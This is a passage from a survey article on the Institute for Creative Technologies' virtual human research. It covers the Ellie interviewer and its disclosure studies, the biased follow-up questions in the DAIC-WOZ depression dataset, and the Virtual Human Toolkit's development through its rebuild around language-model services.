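New Dimensions in Testimony applied the same idea to real people. ICT and the USC Shoah Foundation, which preserves the testimony of Holocaust survivors, spent days filming the survivor Pinchas Gutter answering questions that visitors were likely to ask. The resulting life-like display plays one of thousands of recorded replies. ICT's Natural Language Dialogue group lists the project on its *NPCEditor* page among those connected with that program.

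The main limitation of prepared replies is an advantage here, because the software can choose the wrong recording but can't make a survivor say something they never said. Swartout says that visitors regularly cried, a reaction no other project in a 50-year career had consistently produced, and that they forgot about the AI after a few exchanges. These are again the recollections of someone who worked on the project. Gutter's story could also move people in an ordinary film, so finding out what the conversation adds would require a comparison with filmed testimony.

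### A character that listens

ICT also built a character that listens. The rapport agent, which Gratch developed mainly with Louis-Philippe Morency, analyses a speaker's movements on camera and the pitch, loudness and rhythm of their voice. It responds with nods, smiles and matching changes of posture. The software can do this without interpreting the words, but the timing has to be right, so the team trained statistical models on recordings of people giving feedback to one another.

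Gratch's summary of the experiments is that people felt a social connection with the agent and told it significantly more about themselves than they told agents that didn't give appropriate feedback. The timing of feedback such as nodding also matters. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) cite studies in which well-timed feedback created more rapport than the same kind of feedback at random moments. In *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants’ verbal self-disclosure*, Kang and Gratch studied socially anxious people and included videos of real people in the comparison.

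ICT combined this kind of listening with prepared speech in SimSensei, an interviewer called Ellie. An earlier ICT character, SimCoach, had guided service members to health information online. SimSensei was meant to help clinicians by measuring signs of distress in a person's speech and behaviour, as a supplement to questionnaires. DeVault, Artstein and colleagues (2014), in *SimSensei Kiosk*, describe three stages of development with 351 participants in total:

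1. Human interviewers held 120 face-to-face interviews. The team studied the recordings to find useful questions, ways of showing attention and possible signs of distress.
2. Two hidden operators controlled Ellie in 140 interviews, one choosing among 191 fixed utterances and the other among 23 nonverbal behaviours. A single operator had found it difficult to do both.
3. Software took over from the operators and conducted interviews of 15 to 25 minutes.

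Ellie begins with easy questions, such as where the person is from, then asks about symptoms such as poor sleep, and ends with something positive, such as what the person is proud of. People answer with stories from their own lives, which no list of expected meanings could cover. The automatic Ellie therefore interprets them only shallowly. For example, it classifies a remark as a statement or question and uses a dictionary to judge whether the words are positive or negative.

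The automated system lacked some of the operators' skills. The operators had said "wow!" at surprising moments, but the team dropped these replies because the software lacked the understanding to recognise a surprise. The operators had also sensed when asking a person to say more would lead to a further disclosure, whereas the software relied largely on how long the person had spoken.

The interviews with hidden operators contained measurable signs of distress. On average, participants who scored positive for depression moved their heads less and were less expressive, and their voice quality differed. These differences between groups are far from sufficient to diagnose an individual.

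### What people disclose to a machine

Researchers also used Ellie to test an old idea, that people are more open when nobody is judging them. In a 2014 experiment reported in *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. They told some participants that artificial intelligence controlled Ellie, and others that a person in another room controlled Ellie like a puppet and could see and hear them. In both groups, hidden operators actually controlled Ellie for some participants, and software did for the others. Everyone talked to the same character, with nobody else in the room.

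Gratch and colleagues excluded sessions in which an operator learned which description the participant had heard, and participants who misidentified who was in control. That left 154 people, 77 for each description. They also excluded nine sessions in which the automatic system failed.

People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged than those who believed a person controlled Ellie (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6). They also did less to present themselves in a good light (56.3 against 59.8), though this difference was right at the usual limit of statistical significance. Who actually controlled Ellie made no difference to either score. Gratch and colleagues give the effect on fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but their test statistic implies a modest effect of about 0.4.

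Both scores come from questionnaires filled in after the interview, so they measure willingness to disclose rather than disclosure itself, as Gratch and colleagues acknowledge. Excluding people who got the description wrong also weakens the protection of random assignment, because those who remained in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Gale Lucas led a journal article on the experiment later that year. The 2017 article by Lucas and colleagues cites it for the finding that people gave more personal details when they believed Ellie was automatic.

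The 2017 article reports two studies with military participants. The first took place in 2013 with 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had returned from a year in Afghanistan. The researchers could analyse data from 24 of them. Each participant answered three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) three times, on the Army's official health form, which goes into a service member's record, on an anonymised computer version of the form, and in an interview with the automatic Ellie. They reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymised one and 0.79 to Ellie. The average reported to Ellie differed significantly from each of the other two.

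But the form asked yes-or-no questions, while Ellie asked people to "tell me about" bad dreams or jumpiness. The second study therefore used Ellie's wording on the anonymised form. The 126 service members and veterans reported an average of 1.05 symptoms on the form and 1.21 to Ellie, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). People with low scores on a longer PTSD checklist reported clearly more symptoms to Ellie (0.53) than on the form (0.17), but there was no difference among those with high scores.

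Lucas and colleagues suggest that Ellie could find people whom questionnaires miss. That is possible, but people who report almost no symptoms on a form have little room to report fewer in an interview. In both studies everyone completed the anonymised form before meeting Ellie, so the form may have brought memories to mind. People may also report more when they speak freely than when they tick boxes, with or without a virtual human. The researchers did not check the additional symptoms against a clinical diagnosis, so the interview reports were not necessarily more accurate.

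In the 2025 retrospective, Gratch says the most significant finding of this work is that soldiers disclosed more to artificial interviewers than to human clinicians. If this refers to the 2017 studies, it is wrong about the comparison, because both studies compared Ellie with a form and neither used a clinician as an interviewer. The institute's *Pacific Standard Features ICT Findings Showing People Disclose More* (2014) similarly describes the earlier experiment as a comparison with "an actual human health professional", although every participant talked to Ellie. USC Today described it more accurately, saying that people were more honest when they believed no human observer was involved. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2016 study by other researchers in which people felt more comfortable disclosing to an automated interviewer than to a human one, but that finding is about comfort rather than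 the amount disclosed, and it is not about soldiers.

### The interviews as a dataset

Researchers also used the recordings as data. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (2014) introduced a collection of interviews conducted by people, by Ellie under the control of hidden operators, and by Ellie running automatically. The interviews with hidden operators, known as DAIC-WOZ, became a standard test for software that tries to detect depression. There are 189 of them, with transcripts, audio, measurements of face and gaze, and each participant's score on a depression questionnaire. Developers train a detector on 107 interviews, adjust it on another 35 and can test it on the remaining 47.

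DeVault and colleagues had presented Ellie's consistent questions as an advantage over human interviewers. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, showed that these questions can reveal the answer a detector is meant to find. They trained the same kinds of detector once on only the participants' words and once on only Ellie's. The detectors trained on Ellie's words did better. One reached an F-score of 0.88 on the 35 development interviews, against 0.85 for its counterpart trained on the participants' words.

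Ellie's follow-up questions explain this. She could ask anyone about a past diagnosis of depression, but the operator had her ask questions such as "do you still go to therapy now" only after a "yes". A detector can learn that this question usually indicates a depressed participant and ignore nearly everything else. Burdisso and colleagues found that one detector did as well with only the second half of each interview, where these questions occur, as with the whole interview. With only the first half, its score fell from 0.84 to 0.60. Ellie's words do contain real information, since they reflect what the person has just said, but that information concerns the person's history of treatment. A detector that depends on it has learned little about how depressed people speak and would miss someone who has never sought help.

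*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and added the 47 test interviews. It used two kinds of detector: a graph network that relies on keywords, and Longformer, a language model that takes context into account.

| Interviews and detector | Participant's words only | Ellie's words only |
|---|---|---|
| Development, graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
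| Development, Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Test, graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Test, Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |

On the test interviews, Ellie's words helped only the keyword detector, so the shortcut is less dependable than the 2024 results suggested. The graph network's scores also fell sharply, whichever speaker it learned from. Watawana and colleagues had chosen each detector's settings by its results on the development interviews. There were only 35 of those, 12 from depressed participants, so chance can account for much of a high score. But in a larger collection, where the automatic Ellie asked the questions, Longformer scored higher on the test interviews with the interviewer's words than with the participant's, 0.56 against 0.40. Replacing the human operator with software did not remove the problem, because the software's follow-up questions also depend on what the person has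 said.

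## The Virtual Human Toolkit, from first release to language models

ICT built Ada, Grace and Ellie for particular exhibits and studies. The Virtual Human Toolkit gave outside researchers some of the same software, so that a linguist with a new idea about dialogue would not also have to build an animated body. According to ICT's *News Archive*, the Toolkit's website went online on 14 September 2009, and ICT released a first version to its own staff on 22 October. Academic researchers could request a copy from 10 December. ICT announced the Toolkit more widely in January 2010, in *ICT Virtual Human Toolkit Provides a Free and Common Platform*.

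In 2012, ICT offered the software free on the Toolkit's home page, but only for academic research. By early 2013, ICT had extended the free licence to the US Government, while companies had to ask for a separate one.

The toolkit's example character, Brad, had no speech recognition until July 2010. According to the release notes in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Legacy Documentation*, he sounded like a woman on some versions of Windows until February 2011. Brad got recorded human speech that May, and the toolkit gained a second character, Rachel, in October 2012.

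### One question through the 2013 version

Hartholt, Traum and colleagues (2013), in *All Together Now*, describe a general architecture for virtual humans and present the Toolkit as one way of filling it in. The modules send one another messages through a system called VHMsg. Each type of message has an intended receiver, but the sender broadcasts it to every module. A researcher can therefore replace a module with any program that sends and accepts the same types. Inside MRE's characters, the main modules had used a shared memory instead. By 2013 ICT had settled on seven main messages:

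| Message | Contents | Route in the general architecture | In the 2013 Toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| vrSpeech | The user's words as text, with tone of voice if available | Speech recognition to language understanding | Goes to NPCEditor |
| vrPerception | The user's nonverbal behaviour | Nonverbal understanding to agent | Comes from MultiSense |
| vrNLU | The meaning of the words | Language understanding to agent | NPCEditor covers both steps |
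| vrGenerate | What the agent intends to communicate | Agent to language generation | NPCEditor selects a written reply instead |
| vrGeneration | The wording | Language generation to agent | The designer has already supplied it |
| vrExpress | The wording, with its purpose and emotion if known | Agent to nonverbal behaviour generation | NPCEditor to the Nonverbal Behavior Generator |
| vrSpeak | Instructions for speech and movement | Nonverbal behaviour generation to animation | Nonverbal Behavior Generator to SmartBody |

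When a visitor asks Brad aloud where he works, a module called AcquireSpeech passes the sound to a speech recogniser, such as the free program PocketSphinx. The resulting text goes out as a vrSpeech message.

MultiSense monitors the visitor through a microphone and a webcam or depth camera. Separate trackers follow 66 points on the face, the position and angle of the head, and body posture. MultiSense combines their results to estimate states such as attentiveness, agitation and agreement, and describes them in a format called Perception Markup Language. The general architecture separates measuring a movement from interpreting it, but MultiSense does both.

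This information could change how a visitor's words should be understood, since "yeah" with a nod and a smile means something different from "yeah" with a frown and a shake of the head. The 2013 version made limited use of it. The characters could mirror a visitor's movements and follow their gaze, but NPCEditor chose replies based on the words, and Hartholt and colleagues listed closer integration of MultiSense as future work.

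NPCEditor selects Brad's reply using the statistical matching that ICT had used for Sergeant Blackwell. It then sends the text to the Nonverbal Behavior Generator (NVBG), which adds head movements, gestures and facial expressions. ICT based NVBG's rules on psychological research and annotated recordings of people. A designer can label a reply with its purpose or the speaker's emotion. Without labels, NVBG analyses the sentence's grammar and infers its purpose from the wording. This can produce the wrong gesture. In January 2010, ICT's developers respelled the "I" in "I C T" as "EYE" in Brad's lines to stop him pointing at himself when he named the institute.

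NVBG sends its choices to SmartBody in Behavior Markup Language (BML), a shared format for describing a character's movements and their timing. A BML instruction can require the strongest moment of a gesture to fall on a particular word. SmartBody then finds an animation that meets all the requirements. It calculates where the eyes, head and neck should turn, but relies on large amounts of recorded or hand-made motion for walking and reaching, because whole-body movement is difficult to calculate convincingly. The voice is either recorded or synthesised. Unity, a commercial game engine, draws Brad on the screen.

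### What newcomers could build

Hartholt and colleagues write that a computer-literate person with no background in the field could build a limited question-answering character in less than a day. More advanced characters took up to several weeks, and a new kind of virtual human could require a small group of specialists. Hartholt and colleagues give no details of the evidence for the one-day figure and say they still planned a formal evaluation.

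Close to 400 people had asked to download the Toolkit by then. ICT's project page, which is undated but later, reports more than 6,000 downloads and names five universities that use the software, including Carnegie Mellon and Princeton. Neither figure shows how many people finished building a character.

The kind of character a newcomer could build in a day resembled Sergeant Blackwell rather than the sergeant in MRE. The Toolkit had no model of emotion, no task-driven behaviour and no lasting memory. ICT was still researching all three, and Hartholt and colleagues considered them less suitable for an applied toolkit. ICT also did not release the reasoning characters from SASO. Outside researchers had to add their own modules to give Brad a goal, or to let him gradually come to trust a visitor as Doctor Perez could.

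Two of ICT's own training systems, INOTS for the Navy and ELITE for the Army, work around these gaps. In both, a trainee practises a difficult conversation with a virtual human as part of a larger class. The systems combined NPCEditor and SmartBody with a tutoring program and a branching story, in which a writer planned the possible courses of the conversation in advance.

Hartholt and colleagues promised two additions "shortly": an extension that lets NPCEditor divide a conversation into stages, and FLoReS, a dialogue manager that looks ahead to where a conversation could lead. Neither appears in the release notes up to August 2022. ICT added the rapport agent in 2012, but removed it from the download in 2015 and asked interested researchers to contact the institute.

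Outside criticism focused on the gestures. Yoon, Park and colleagues wrote in *SGToolkit* (2021) that the Toolkit and a similar product for robots were not widely used because each depended on a specific platform and on hand-written rules linking words to gestures. They found the movements repetitive and the transitions unnatural. If a sentence contained none of the listed words, the character stayed still or moved randomly. Because the rules used only text, the software also could not match gestures to the stress in a speaker's voice. The researchers instead trained a neural network on TED talks and let designers correct its gestures by setting particular poses or a general style.

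Yoon and colleagues were introducing a competing tool, and their description of NVBG as a list of words leaves out its grammatical analysis and optional labels for purpose and emotion. But rules based on text are prone to mistakes like the one with "I C T". The complaint about platforms applies better to the complete Toolkit, which ran mainly on Windows, than to its parts. In *GRETA*, Grimaldi, Galland and colleagues (2025) connect NVBG to a separate French platform for virtual characters, where it works alongside another gesture planner.

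### A rebuild around interchangeable services

In 2022 Hartholt and colleagues set out a new design in *Re-architecting the Virtual Human Toolkit*. By then companies were selling speech recognition, synthetic voices and language software as online services, and a researcher might want to compare several of them. *Creating Virtual Worlds With the Virtual Human Toolkit* (Hartholt and Mozgai, 2023) explains how ICT was joining the Toolkit to RIDE, the Rapid Integration & Development Environment. RIDE began because the Army wanted to try out designs for its next generation of training simulators.

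RIDE has three layers. A game engine at the bottom handles graphics, physics and sound. A middle layer adds functions for simulations, such as terrain and connections to AI services, and individual projects sit on top. The middle layer defines a common interface for each function. A speech recogniser, for instance, must accept sound and return text in a fixed form, whichever company made it. Developers write a small adapter for each service, so researchers can switch services without changing the rest of the character's software.

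The team kept VHMsg so that projects could still use the older modules. In 2023 they showed three commercial question-answering services side by side in one running program. Hartholt, Leeds and colleagues (2024) showed the same kind of comparison with two large language models, ChatGPT and Claude, in *Multidisciplinary Research & Development of Multi-Agents and Virtual Humans*. The developers found it straightforward to add other models once they had connected ChatGPT.

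*ICT Showcases Virtual Human Toolkit at IVA 2025* reports that ICT demonstrated the new version at the IVA conference in Berlin in September 2025 and promised to release it that autumn on the code-sharing site GitHub. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies (2026) did not announce the GitHub version until the week of the following year's conference. It runs on computers, phones, web browsers and the Quest 3 headset, and its licence covers non-commercial research and education. ICT is also developing Studio, a tool for building and running studies in a web browser without writing code.

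The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Virtual Human Toolkit* page lists more than 20 supported services and technologies, among them:

| Function | Online services | Software on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech | Azure Speech, Google Gemini | Faster-Whisper |
| Producing the reply | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, AWS Lex | Ollama, vLLM, Rasa |
| Producing the voice | ElevenLabs, AWS Polly | Kokoro, Piper |
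| Observing the user | AWS Rekognition, Azure Face | OpenFace, DeepFace |

Swapping one service for another can affect other parts of the character. In *TAC-Twin*, Hartholt, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that ElevenLabs produced better voices than AWS Polly, but Polly also supplied the timing of each speech sound, which the software needs for accurate lip movements. A designer had to choose between a better voice and better lip movements, though the common interface makes it easy to try both options.

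The *TAC-Twin* article also describes how to turn one photograph of a soldier into an animated double in about 20 minutes. That figure is the sum of approximate times for each step, including six minutes for refining the face and body. Hartholt and colleagues report that the final polishing took a disproportionate amount of time, so 20 minutes is probably enough for a usable double but not a finished one. They want to find out whether people learn better with a double of themselves than with a generic character, but the article reports no results from users.

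The way the Toolkit generates gestures has changed less than the way it generates dialogue. NVBG is still the only option for generating nonverbal behaviour in the 2025 list of services, so a character may speak sentences from a current language model while rules from the earlier Toolkit determine when it nods. The complaint about dependence on one platform is now much weaker, although the project still requires Unity.

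### Written and generated replies

NPCEditor retrieves prewritten answers. In the rebuilt Toolkit, a designer can instead write instructions for a language model and supply background material as plain text files. When somebody asks a question, the software searches these files for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which writes the answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search can use keywords alone or a commercial service that also finds passages with a similar meaning.

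A language model lets a character give a wider range of replies, but the designer has less control over them. A character with stored replies can speak only lines that somebody has approved. Designers can influence a language model with instructions and background material, but nobody reviews its replies before the character speaks them. For this reason, ICT did not use generated replies in the prototype of Battle Buddy, a phone app for preventing suicide among veterans. Clinicians, writers, veterans and other specialists wrote and reviewed every line. The software gave each line a temporary synthetic voice, lip movements and gestures so that the team could watch the character perform it and make revisions. The team could also move or delete the automatic gestures on a timeline. Once the script was final, a professional actor recorded it.

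The main drawback of stored replies is the work of writing them. A language model needs far less written material, but online services can charge for every conversation, and users of the Toolkit must set up their own accounts. Running a model locally avoids these fees and keeps participants' data on the users' own machines, but it requires suitable hardware. Researchers have valued virtual humans partly because they behave consistently, and language models may make them less consistent. Two participants who ask the same question can get different answers, and a company may replace its model halfway through a study.

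NPCEditor and language models also make different errors. When NPCEditor fails, Brad gives an approved answer to the wrong question or says he can't help, and the visitor usually notices. A language model can give a fluent, relevant answer that is false, which is harder to notice. Background material makes this less likely, but the search may miss the relevant passage, or the model may misstate it. The articles on the rebuild report no experiment comparing generated replies with selected ones, so the size of these differences in a Toolkit character is unknown.

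Language models also provide some of what the 2013 version lacked. A model can play a suspicious doctor who softens after an offer of medicine, without a trust score or a task model. But then there is no trust score to show the captain afterwards, whereas SASO's annotated transcripts included one. A language model can write an explanation of its behaviour, but that explanation is also generated and may not describe what caused the reply.

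### The programme in 2026

Skip Rizzo, who directs ICT's work on medical virtual reality, co-developed Sidekick, a conversational platform that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) recently approved. Bathurst reports that ten VA specialists selected thousands of pages on healthcare, employment, housing and education benefits. The specialists decide which information Sidekick may use and which subjects it covers. The AI finds the relevant material, conducts the conversation, and can refer a veteran to a person when a case needs individual judgment.

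This gives the experts control over the sources, whereas Battle Buddy's team controlled every sentence. Each approach suits its task, because a scriptwriter can't anticipate every combination of circumstances in veterans' questions about benefits, while a badly worded reply to someone in a crisis could do serious harm. The VA spent months reviewing Sidekick's privacy, safety and accuracy before approving it. Approval is a meaningful check, but it does not show how often veterans get correct answers or whether more of them get the help they are entitled to. Rizzo is now working on a similar app for parents in the first 100 days after a child's autism diagnosis.

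Gratch's group has turned to emotion in language models. Hill describes research by Ala Tak, supervised by Gratch, that maps emotional reasoning inside these models and examines how biased appraisals could affect coaching or decision support. Gratch and Marsella wrote EMA's appraisal rules themselves, but nobody writes such rules for a language model, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour or internal calculations how it gets from an event to an emotion. Bin Han, also at ICT, studies whether simulated characters can show introversion or extraversion in their language and movement without hand-written scripts.

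Swartout retired as ICT's chief science officer on 1 February 2026, according to Hill (2025), in *Announcement of the Retirement of Dr. William Swartout, Chief Science Officer, ICT*. One of his last projects there was helping to set up a research centre on AI in education. Arno Hartholt leads the Toolkit and directs the Integrated Virtual Humans Group. Gratch directs the Affective Computing Group and, according to USC Dornsife's *Jonathan Gratch* page, is a research professor of computer science and psychology.
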